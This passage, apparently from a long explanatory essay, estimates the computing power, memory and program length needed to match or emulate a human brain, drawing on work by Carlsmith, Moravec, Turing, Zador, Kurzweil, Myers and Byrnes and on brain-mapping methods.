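Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's study and now runs Anthropic, argued that a neuron's shape limits how much computation its dendrites can add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites uses 1,000 FLOP to add up the inputs and 10 FLOP (a generous allowance) to apply a threshold or some other non-linear operation to the total, for 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which adds up its own 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear operation, the branches use 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOP and the cell body another 20, for 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs,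 and even at that maximum the computation rises only about elevenfold. The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because it compares FLOP per time step, while Carlsmith's budget for synapses counts FLOP only when spikes arrive. If each branch needs updating every millisecond, a hundred branches could multiply that budget by a hundred.

The best-known evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computation comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who released their work as a preprint in 2019 and published it in the journal *Neuron* in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. They then removed the model's NMDA receptors, whose channels open fully only if the right chemical arrives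 while the voltage is already raised. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network needs. Its first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications for each simulated millisecond, where 1,278 is the number of inputs and 35 is the width of the time window. The other six layers perform 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is around 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons this way would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about two million times his central estimate.

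This estimate is almost certainly too high, because scaling by 10¹¹ treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, although fewer than a fifth of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that someone would find a smaller network, and in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues did. Their model, which has slowly fading memory variables and groups its inputs into branches as a dendrite does, matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. If each number requires 2 FLOP per millisecond, the whole brain needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Changing only the network therefore lowered the estimate a thousandfold. Both groups were imitating a computer model of a neuron, and nobody knows how closely that model matches a living cell receiving natural inputs.

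Something can also be hard to predict without doing much useful computing. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that forecasters need to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which researchers would try to teach a single living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

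In at least one case, complicated machinery inside a neuron appears to perform a simple calculation. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body amounts to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. Without knowing this, a programmer would have to simulate the dendrites in whatever detail seemed safe, instead of writing the formula in one line.

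### Why more detail costs so much more

The computing power a simulation needs is the number of objects it tracks, times the FLOP needed to update each one, times the updates per second. Finer detail raises all three. A model of proteins has far more objects than a model of neurons, and proteins change much faster. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms usually cover only picoseconds to nanoseconds (trillionths to billionths of a second), while ion channels operate over milliseconds or longer.

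Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, excluding the extreme case of tracking single molecules. Their estimate is 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons and 10²⁵ for a model that includes the chemicals of each cell's metabolism. Henry Markram, who led a large project to simulate the brain, put a very detailed simulation at 10¹⁸ and a molecular one at 4 × 10²⁹. The range won't narrow until neuroscientists find out which details matter. This uncertainty matters far more for brain emulation than for task equivalence, which can use any method found to need less computing power.

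### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided the question of detail by starting from a job that robots could already do. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement. He credited it with processing about ten images a second, each of a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

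1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

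The result depends heavily on scaling by volume. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count instead lowers the answer to 10¹² instructions per second.

The robot programs also may not have done everything the retina does. Later researchers trained deep networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, and the ones Carlsmith looked at needed at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a retina with a million output cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives these networks little weight, for much the same reasons that apply to Beniaguev's. The retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, because signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction and it lacks some of the dendritic behaviour that makes cortical neurons hard to model.

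Other people have scaled up from other parts of the brain. Kurzweil got 10¹⁴ calculations a second from a model of how the brain locates sounds and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The engineer Eric Drexler compared deep-learning systems for vision, speech and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and also concluded that 10¹⁵ was enough. Carlsmith trusts this method less than counting spikes, though he takes estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

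### The energy limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

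20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Sandberg's published figure, which Carlsmith cites, is about twice as high because it uses a smaller minimum energy than the formula gives at this temperature.

Converting bits to FLOP requires a further assumption. An addition that takes two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer discards about 8 bits, which would limit the brain to just under 10²¹ additions a second.

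This ceiling does not hold in every case. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and a process that keeps enough information to run backwards can in principle avoid it. Simulating a process that uses very little energy can also take an enormous number of FLOP. The ceiling therefore applies to a machine that does the same useful computing as the brain, not to a simulation of the brain's physics. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but he considers it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more computing power than the ceiling allows.

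The brain probably processes far less information than thermodynamics allows for the energy it uses. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for the information they handle. If that held for the whole brain, it would process between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. This range is close to the estimate from counting spikes, although bits are not equivalent to FLOP.

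The communication method has received the least attention. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many messages per second pass between the brain's neurons and compared this with a standard measure of how fast computers move data between the points of a network. Among the few computers it examined, communication speed rose in proportion to FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would be equivalent to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There's no strong reason to think it does, since wiring makes up a far larger share of a brain's material than of a computer's. Carlsmith did not vet the estimate.

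### Whether far less would do, or far more

If the methods behind them are sound, all these figures show how much computing power would be enough, but not the minimum needed. Arithmetic shows how much lower the minimum can be. Moravec rated people's general ability to calculate at less than one instruction per second. Multiplying numbers by simulating a person multiplying them would therefore waste nearly all of the 10¹⁴ instructions per second that he allowed for the brain. Arithmetic is an extreme case because people are so bad at it, and nobody knows how much of the brain's other work has a similar shortcut.

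Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks the shortcuts can greatly reduce the computing power needed. He has said that a superintelligence could probably run a mind equal to a human's, at human speed, on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if human researchers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995. He offered no calculation, and his claim about the 286 is hard to believe. The processor can address only 16 megabytes of memory and executes a few million instructions a second. By Moravec's estimate, the retina handles 10 million image points a second, so a mind on a 286 would have to ignore most of what it saw.

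A more moderate case for a low figure starts from the bottom of Carlsmith's range. With 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per spike, simulating the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a program that used the brain's methods without simulating its cells should need less. On this view, one gaming graphics card is enough. The weak point is that the reduction depends on someone understanding the brain's methods well enough to rewrite them for a chip.

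On the other side, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated in 2015 that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s. He modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, the kind used to recognise images, because he thought spikes in the dendrites do similar work. Most of his total came from the cerebellum, where a single Purkinje cell may have 100,000 synapses. He considered this a lower bound, since it leaves out the proteins and genes that also change how a neuron responds. He thought it naive to expect engineers to match the brain with much less computing power, because the brain uses so much energy that evolution must have made it highly efficient.

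Evolution, however, had only slow cells and a limited food supply, and it selected for survival and reproduction. A brain could be close to the best that cells can do and still be a wasteful design for a chip. Dettmers's figure also counts the operations in his model of a neuron, so it has the same weakness as Beniaguev's, which fell a thousandfold when someone tried a better-suited model. The first step of the old argument is that doing what the brain does takes computing power on the brain's scale. Supporting that claim requires knowing the minimum computing power needed, which none of these methods provides.

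### Chips, supercomputers and memory

Rubin, the data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in January 2026, has a rated speed of roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the precision that Carlsmith thought adequate. Dividing the estimates by that speed gives the number of chips each would need:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | less than a thousandth of one |
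| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | about a seventeenth of one |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 6 |
| Every neuron as Spieler's network | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 120 |
| Every neuron as Beniaguev's network | 2 × 10²¹ | 120,000 |
| Emulation including metabolism | 10²⁵ | 600 million |

Real programs rarely reach a chip's rated speed, so the actual numbers would be several times higher. Even so, only the last row is out of reach. Colossus, a cluster that xAI built in 2024, already had 100,000 chips of an older type.

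Storing a brain's synaptic strengths would take far more chips than doing its arithmetic, which would need only a fraction of one. A Rubin chip holds 288 gigabytes. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill about 350 chips, and 10¹⁵ would fill about 3,500.

The simulation's data must also move from memory to the processor. A Rubin chip can read 22 terabytes a second, enough to go through its 288 gigabytes of memory about 76 times. A simulation with millisecond steps has to read all its data 1,000 times a second, so it would need about 4,500 chips instead of 350, each with most of its memory empty. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would avoid nearly all of this traffic, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would also cut the computing by a few orders of magnitude. But this method works badly for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which change continuously, and most simulation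 software doesn't yet support it. Spikes would also still have to travel between chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and that of the links between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, that compounds to a factor of about 59,000 for processing, 110 for memory and 29 for the links.

Supercomputers built for science have more memory relative to their speed. El Capitan in California, which led the TOP500 ranking in November 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, eighteen times the top of Carlsmith's range. Its fast memory holds 5.4 petabytes, enough for five bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses but only about half of the 10 petabytes that Izhikevich wanted for his simulation.

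A machine that only has to do the brain's tasks may not need a byte for every synapse. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 10 gigabytes, which fits easily on one chip. The brain might use many synapses to hold each bit, either because single synapses are unreliable or because the same knowledge has to be available in many places. But nobody has measured how much a brain stores. The figure could be considerably higher, judging by people with exceptional memories such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew thousands of books nearly by heart.

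Moravec expected memory and speed to grow together. He observed that throughout the history of computing up to 1998, machines had offered about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second. His estimates for the brain, 100 million of each, fitted the same ratio. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once that much hardware cost $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, and performs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If a FLOP counts as an instruction, his forecast for processing came true on time, but the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of what he said a brain would need.

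## How long the program would be

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated how long people would need to write a program that could play his imitation game. His modest target was that an average judge, after five minutes of questions, should have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought the brain used most of its capacity for visual impressions, so he guessed that 10⁹ bits would be enough, at least if the machine's human rival was blind. That is 125 megabytes, half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and about 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he worked with.

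Turing wrote about 1,000 bits of program a day. He reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. The multiplication is right, but only if nobody takes a day off:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 = 1.095 × 10⁹

With 250 working days a year, the total falls to 7.5 × 10⁸ bits, and the job takes 67 years. The estimate also treats the whole store as program to be written, though a machine needs part of its store as working space, and it assumes that the sixty people know what to write.

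### Programming a child

Turing wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers would need to program only the state at birth, and could then teach the machine the rest. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism was small enough to program easily. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child.

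Nobody would get the child machine right on the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it, while evolution depends on random mutations.

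A teacher still has to get the information into the machine. Turing noted that if a pupil receives only rewards and punishments, the amount of information he receives can't exceed their number. If each carries one bit, a teacher who gives one every second needs 32 years to convey 10⁹ bits. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as a simple language in which the teacher could give orders. He left open how much the programmers should build in, and thought they might include a complete system of logic. His hope that a newborn's brain contains little mechanism was a guess, published three years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

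### The shortest description of what a brain does

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture published in 1951, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could write down in the ordinary way what a brain does. He started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's proof that a network of simplified neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Their proof does not establish whether the network would be a practical size or whether people can produce the description.

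Von Neumann's example was recognising triangles. It is easy to describe how to recognise one with three straight sides. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps, and triangles suggested only by shading, and each kind makes the description longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the ability to see that two shapes are alike, which is a tiny part of seeing analogies. Nobody could say whether a full account would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or more than anyone could write. He suggested that describing the connections of the visual brain might be the simplest way to define a visual analogy.

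Mathematicians made this idea precise in the 1960s. The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, U is some fixed computer, and p is a program that makes U print x. The digits 01 repeated a million times have a very short description, because a program can repeat them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be the output of a program that short. Switching to another computer changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. No general method can find the shortest program, so people can show that a description of some length exists but usually can't rule out a shorter one.

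A complete wiring diagram, together with a simulator that runs it, is one program for the brain's behaviour. So, apart from a few bits to join the two parts,

K(behaviour) ≤ K(wiring) + K(simulator)

Von Neumann suggested, in effect, that the two sides are nearly equal, because a much shorter program would not behave the same way. He said only that this was possible, and nobody has proved it. If it is true, it gives the old argument's third step considerable support, because any program that reproduced the brain's behaviour would contain about as much information as the brain's wiring.

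But the wiring might have a description far shorter than a list of its connections. A short description can also take a great deal of computation to use. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of a one-sentence rule for wiring a network: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. Following this rule takes an enormous search.

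### The wiring list and the genome

To list an adult brain's connections, someone would have to name the neuron that each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the list needs

10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 450 terabytes. Sandberg's figure of 100 terabytes was lower because he allowed one byte per synapse, and the address alone takes four and a half. A cleverer code could save about 9 bits per synapse, since the order in which the list gives a neuron's synapses doesn't matter, but recording the strengths would add a few bits back. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the list would be ten times as long.

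The human genome has about 3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, so the whole genome holds

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits

or 775 megabytes. The wiring list is about 580,000 times as long. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He puts it at six orders of magnitude or more, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats the figure, although his own numbers give 5.8.

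Small animals could in principle inherit their whole wiring diagram. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection between them takes 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 2 × 10⁸. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human wiring list is too long to inherit this way, so most of it must come from growth rules, chance or learning.

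These have very different consequences for someone writing the program. A one-line growth rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size. Chance also adds little to the program's length, provided that any typical result will do, because the program can include a random-number generator. Learning is different because the builders have to get the learned information from somewhere.

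Nobody knows how much of the wiring list comes from learning. A person who stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which is thirteen times the size of the genome but only about one part in 45,000 of the list. To fill the whole list from experience in the same time, a person would have to store 4.6 million bits a second. If the rate of 100 bits a second is even roughly right, nearly all of the list records chance, repetition or the results of growth rules, and a machine that only has to do the brain's tasks can ignore that part. Someone who wants to copy a particular person's brain can't ignore it, because nobody knows how to tell which connections in the list hold the person's memories.

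### Kurzweil and Myers

In 2010 Kurzweil used the genome to estimate the length of the program. He said that the design of the brain is in the genome, which takes up about 800 million bytes, or 50 million after lossless compression removes the repetition. About half of that describes the brain, he said, which makes 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough.

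The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". In his view the genome is data, and the program is the development of the organism, in which billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he said Kurzweil would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB's sequence doesn't reveal what it does, because its effects depend on the other proteins it interacts with, so biologists had to do experiments to find out.

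Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He was answering people who thought a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines of code, and claimed only that the genome limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He had already made this point in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, where he estimated that the brain's connections hold a million times as much information as the genome and explained the difference by randomness followed by self-organisation.

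In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that measuring the seed of a process puts no upper limit on the complexity of what grows from it. He said that, by Kurzweil's reasoning, someone could count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games contain very little information. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) also rejected Kurzweil's inference from the genome to the brain.

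Kurzweil's number is about the right size, but he got it by the wrong method. Compressing 3.1 billion bases into 50 million bytes leaves 0.13 bits per base. In tests reported in *DNA-COMPACT*, good compressors needed about 1.9 bits per base on short human sequences. They do somewhat better on whole chromosomes, but still need far more than 0.13. Kurzweil's usual example of repetition was Alu, a sequence of about 300 bases that makes up roughly a tenth of the genome. Its copies have come to differ over millions of years, so a lossless compressor has to store the differences. Even deleting every copy would shrink the genome by only about a tenth.

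A better way to shorten the genome is to leave out the parts that seem to do nothing. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated how much of it natural selection protects from change. Their percentage gives

0.082 × 3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁸ bits

or 64 megabytes. A later comparison of 240 species, which *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* describes, puts the protected share at about 13 per cent, or 100 megabytes. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes is not far off. His division of the genome into halves is harder to defend, because most genes are active in the brain and many of the same genes also build other organs.

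Myers is wrong about the limit if complexity means description length. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, so the digits' shortest description is no longer than that program, however complicated they look. Development can add information only from outside the genome, through the egg cell, the environment or chance. An operating system is long because thousands of people typed it in from outside the processor, so it is a good analogy for what a brain learns but a poor one for how it grows. Myers also pointed out that each of the cortex's main neurons is unique and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. But identical twins' neurons differ too, and both twins can think, so a builder needs neurons that vary in the right way but doesn't need to reproduce any particular set of variations.

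But he is right that the cell belongs in the calculation. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* explains that a gene codes for a protein only in a cell and an environment with the right resources. It is hard to say how many bits this adds. Most of the proteins in the egg come from the mother's genome, as does the womb. Human DNA has about 28 million sites that can carry a methyl group, a chemical mark that affects which genes are active, and recording one bit for each takes only 3.5 megabytes. Nobody has measured the rest, but even if the cell contributed a thousand times as much information as the genome, the wiring list would still be nearly 600 times longer than the total.

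Myers's objection is strongest against anyone who hopes to run the genome as a program. A million lines of genome would be written for a machine made of cells, so running them on a computer would require simulating the chemistry of the growing embryo, the kind of detailed simulation that takes the most computing power. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to work out everything an unknown protein does from its sequence. He was right, although that year Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict most proteins' shapes, which he had called an essential first step.

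The different lengths are easier to compare as work for Turing's sixty programmers, each writing 1,000 bits a day without a day off:

| What they write | Bits | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's million lines | 2 × 10⁸ | 25 megabytes | 9 years |
| Protected part of the genome (8.2 per cent) | 5.1 × 10⁸ | 64 megabytes | 23 years |
| Program for the imitation game | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes | 46 years |
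| Whole genome | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 775 megabytes | 280 years |
| Adult wiring list | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 450 terabytes | 160 million years |

These times cover only typing the program. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's count, quadrillions of animals to produce the genome, so a program of that length could be very hard to find even though it is short enough to write.

### Growing networks from small genomes

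Zador thinks the bottleneck may be useful as well as unavoidable. A genome too small to list connections has to store general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so human genomes could presumably have been larger. He also thinks animals are born with much of their behaviour. Spiders hunt from birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species.

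In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of numbers can produce a much larger network that works without further training. They gave every neuron in the large network a binary label. A small network, representing the genome, took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its connection strengths, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

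On handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973. The simplest digit reader has 7,850, about four times as many as the small network. The rebuilt network read 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any training, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained one. When the small network had only 613 numbers, the rebuilt one read 79 per cent correctly. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold scored 76 per cent, against 89 per cent with full training. The method worked best on a video game, where performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

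So a working network can have a far shorter description than a list of its weights. But the brain's ratio is about 580,000, far higher than any reached in the experiments. The compressed networks started out better than random ones but then learned no faster, and starting from the digit network made it slightly harder to learn to recognise clothes. The researchers also found the short description by repeatedly training the long one, so their method shows that a short program exists but not how to find it with less computation.

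In some cases the savings grow with the size of the network. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks out of repeated modules and trained them to determine whether the last few digits of a binary sequence had an odd or even sum. Remembering one more digit took one more module. With 80 neurons in each module, training the links directly means training 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights for every new link between modules. When a small network generated the links instead, the number of trained parameters hardly rose as the task got longer. This is a favourable case, because each extra digit requires nearly the same computation as the last.

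In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) came closer to imitating biological growth. Their genome is a list of 54 numbers that control how simulated chemicals spread, when cells divide and where axons grow. Starting from one cell, it might produce a network of seven neurons and 13 connections, whose task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. At this size, the genome is longer than a list of the network's connections.

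The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to find a good genome. Medvid and colleagues generated 50,000 genomes at random. About 95 per cent grew networks that did badly, and only 769 grew networks that balanced the pole almost perfectly. They then let the connections change with use, choosing the best learning settings for each network separately. Moderately good networks often improved a lot, but the bad ones gained an average of about two points out of 500. In these tiny networks, at least, learning could not make up for bad initial wiring.

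### How much of the brain learns from scratch

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends Turing's picture of the child's brain as a notebook. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he argues that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He means that these parts, like an artificial network with random starting weights, produce signals no more useful to the animal than chance until they have learned something during its lifetime. They include the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region beneath the cortex. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which work from birth and help steer what the rest learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises this division of the brain into a learning system and a steering system.

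In Byrnes's account, learning from scratch still depends on the genome, which supplies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. The cortex alone has about 180 distinguishable areas.

Part of his evidence is that the cortex looks much the same whether it handles vision, language or movement. One learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this, just as engineers can train the same type of artificial network to produce text, images or music. He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. Their connections seem random at a small scale, so the cells that receive the mixtures have to learn what each one means. The genome could hardly specify these connections, since even one bit per granule cell would take eight times as many bits as the genome holds.

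Byrnes's hypothesis is hard to test directly, even in babies. It predicts that anything useful newborns do should come from the brainstem or hypothalamus, but researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Older babies have had time to learn, and by three months they have been awake for about 4 million seconds. Byrnes says he is most persuaded by how well his hypothesis explains other facts about the brain, which will carry less weight with people who doubt his explanations.

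Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex comes with specialised modules. Byrnes disagrees, and counts Zador among his opponents too. Some of Zador's examples fit either view. Mice flee from a looming shape without learning to, for instance, but Byrnes attributes this to a brainstem circuit. Faces are harder for Byrnes to explain, because monkeys that have never seen a face still prefer faces when they first see them, and Zador attributes this ability partly to a specialised area of the cortex.

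This dispute affects how much of the inherited program is learning algorithms and how much is specific skills, but the whole program has to fit within the limit set by the genome and the cell. Byrnes expects the learning algorithms to be simple compared with what they learn, just as the code that trains an artificial network is far shorter than the weights it produces. A machine might not need everything the genome supplies, since some infants recover fully from brain damage, and people without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job. Byrnes thinks it could still take five years or a hundred to work out the brain's learning algorithms.

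## Copying a brain

Copying a brain requires understanding its parts but not the whole. If every model neuron responds to its inputs as the real one does, and all the connections are right, the model should behave like the brain.

Enthusiasts had already copied the 6502 chip in this way before Jonas and Kording studied it. They photographed the silicon through a microscope, traced the wires and transistors in the pictures, and built a simulation that ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording then disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining 385 affected only one game. A neuroscientist might have called these the "Donkey Kong transistors", although they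 only carry out simple steps that one game needed. The activity of a few transistors also followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but this didn't help explain what they did.

So the copy worked even though standard neuroscientific methods could not explain it. But the enthusiasts could rely on what engineers already knew about how a transistor behaves as a switch. Brain researchers lack equivalent knowledge of neurons, which come in many types and whose behaviour depends on ion channels and receptors that a wiring map leaves out.

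### From tissue to a running model

To map the wiring, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Following an axon for one millimetre takes 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, and the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. A single error can cut a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour, which gives the model connections the animal never had. Some of these errors can be spotted because the traced neuron has an implausible shape.

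The images show where synapses are and how big they are, but little about which chemicals they use or which receptors detect them. Modellers have to infer whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Holler and colleagues (2021), cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, measured synapses in mouse cortex electrically, then imaged them, and found that size reliably predicts strength. Gap junctions, the contacts through which neurons pass current directly to each other, are only about two nanometres wide, and wiring maps often miss them.

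Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers who want to record the same animal's neural activity must do so first. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically modify neurons to glow when calcium flows in during activity. This can cover most of a young zebrafish's brain about once a second, which is too slow to pick out single spikes. Electrodes can time each spike to the millisecond, but in a few thousand neurons at most. Nobody has recorded every spike from 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, Maximilian Schons (2025) puts the largest share of neurons recorded individually at about 80 per cent in larval zebrafish, 50 per cent in *C. elegans*, 2 per cent in mice, 1 per cent in fruit flies and practically none in people.

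The next step is to choose equations for the neurons and synapses and find values for their parameters. Recording a brain's activity is often not enough to do this. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C's voltage rises by 4 units whenever they do. The connections from A and B to C could have strengths of 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 2 and 2, and the recordings would be the same. Stimulating A alone would show how strong its connection is. Researchers can do this with optogenetics, in which they give neurons light-sensitive proteins so that light switches them on or off. Without such experiments, a model may match every recording but wrongly predict what happens when someone silences a neuron.

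The same ambiguity affects models of whole brains. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026), a review of simplified brain models, warns that a model can match large-scale brain signals without identifying the molecular cause. It also explains that modellers cannot try every setting because detailed simulations take too long. One detailed model of part of a rat's cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to produce ten minutes of activity, so trying a thousand settings one after another would take 16 years.

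A running brain model needs a body, because what an animal senses depends on how it has just moved. The body can be virtual, but its builders have to decide how the model's neurons drive the muscles and which of the body's hormones to include. Lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain was copied correctly. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly with 67 body segments and trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control it. The fly walked, flew and made rapid turns like a real one, though the network's wiring was not copied from a fly.

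Finally, researchers test the model. In ZAPBench, a test based on recordings from one larval zebrafish, a program receives 10 seconds of activity and must predict the next 30 seconds in more than 70,000 neurons. Zador and colleagues (2023) proposed judging behaviour instead, by checking whether a virtual animal in a new environment acts just like the real one. These tests measure different abilities, so a program could do well on ZAPBench without being able to swim, while Vaxenburg's fly might do well on a behavioural test even if it didn't match the activity of any real neuron.

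### The worm

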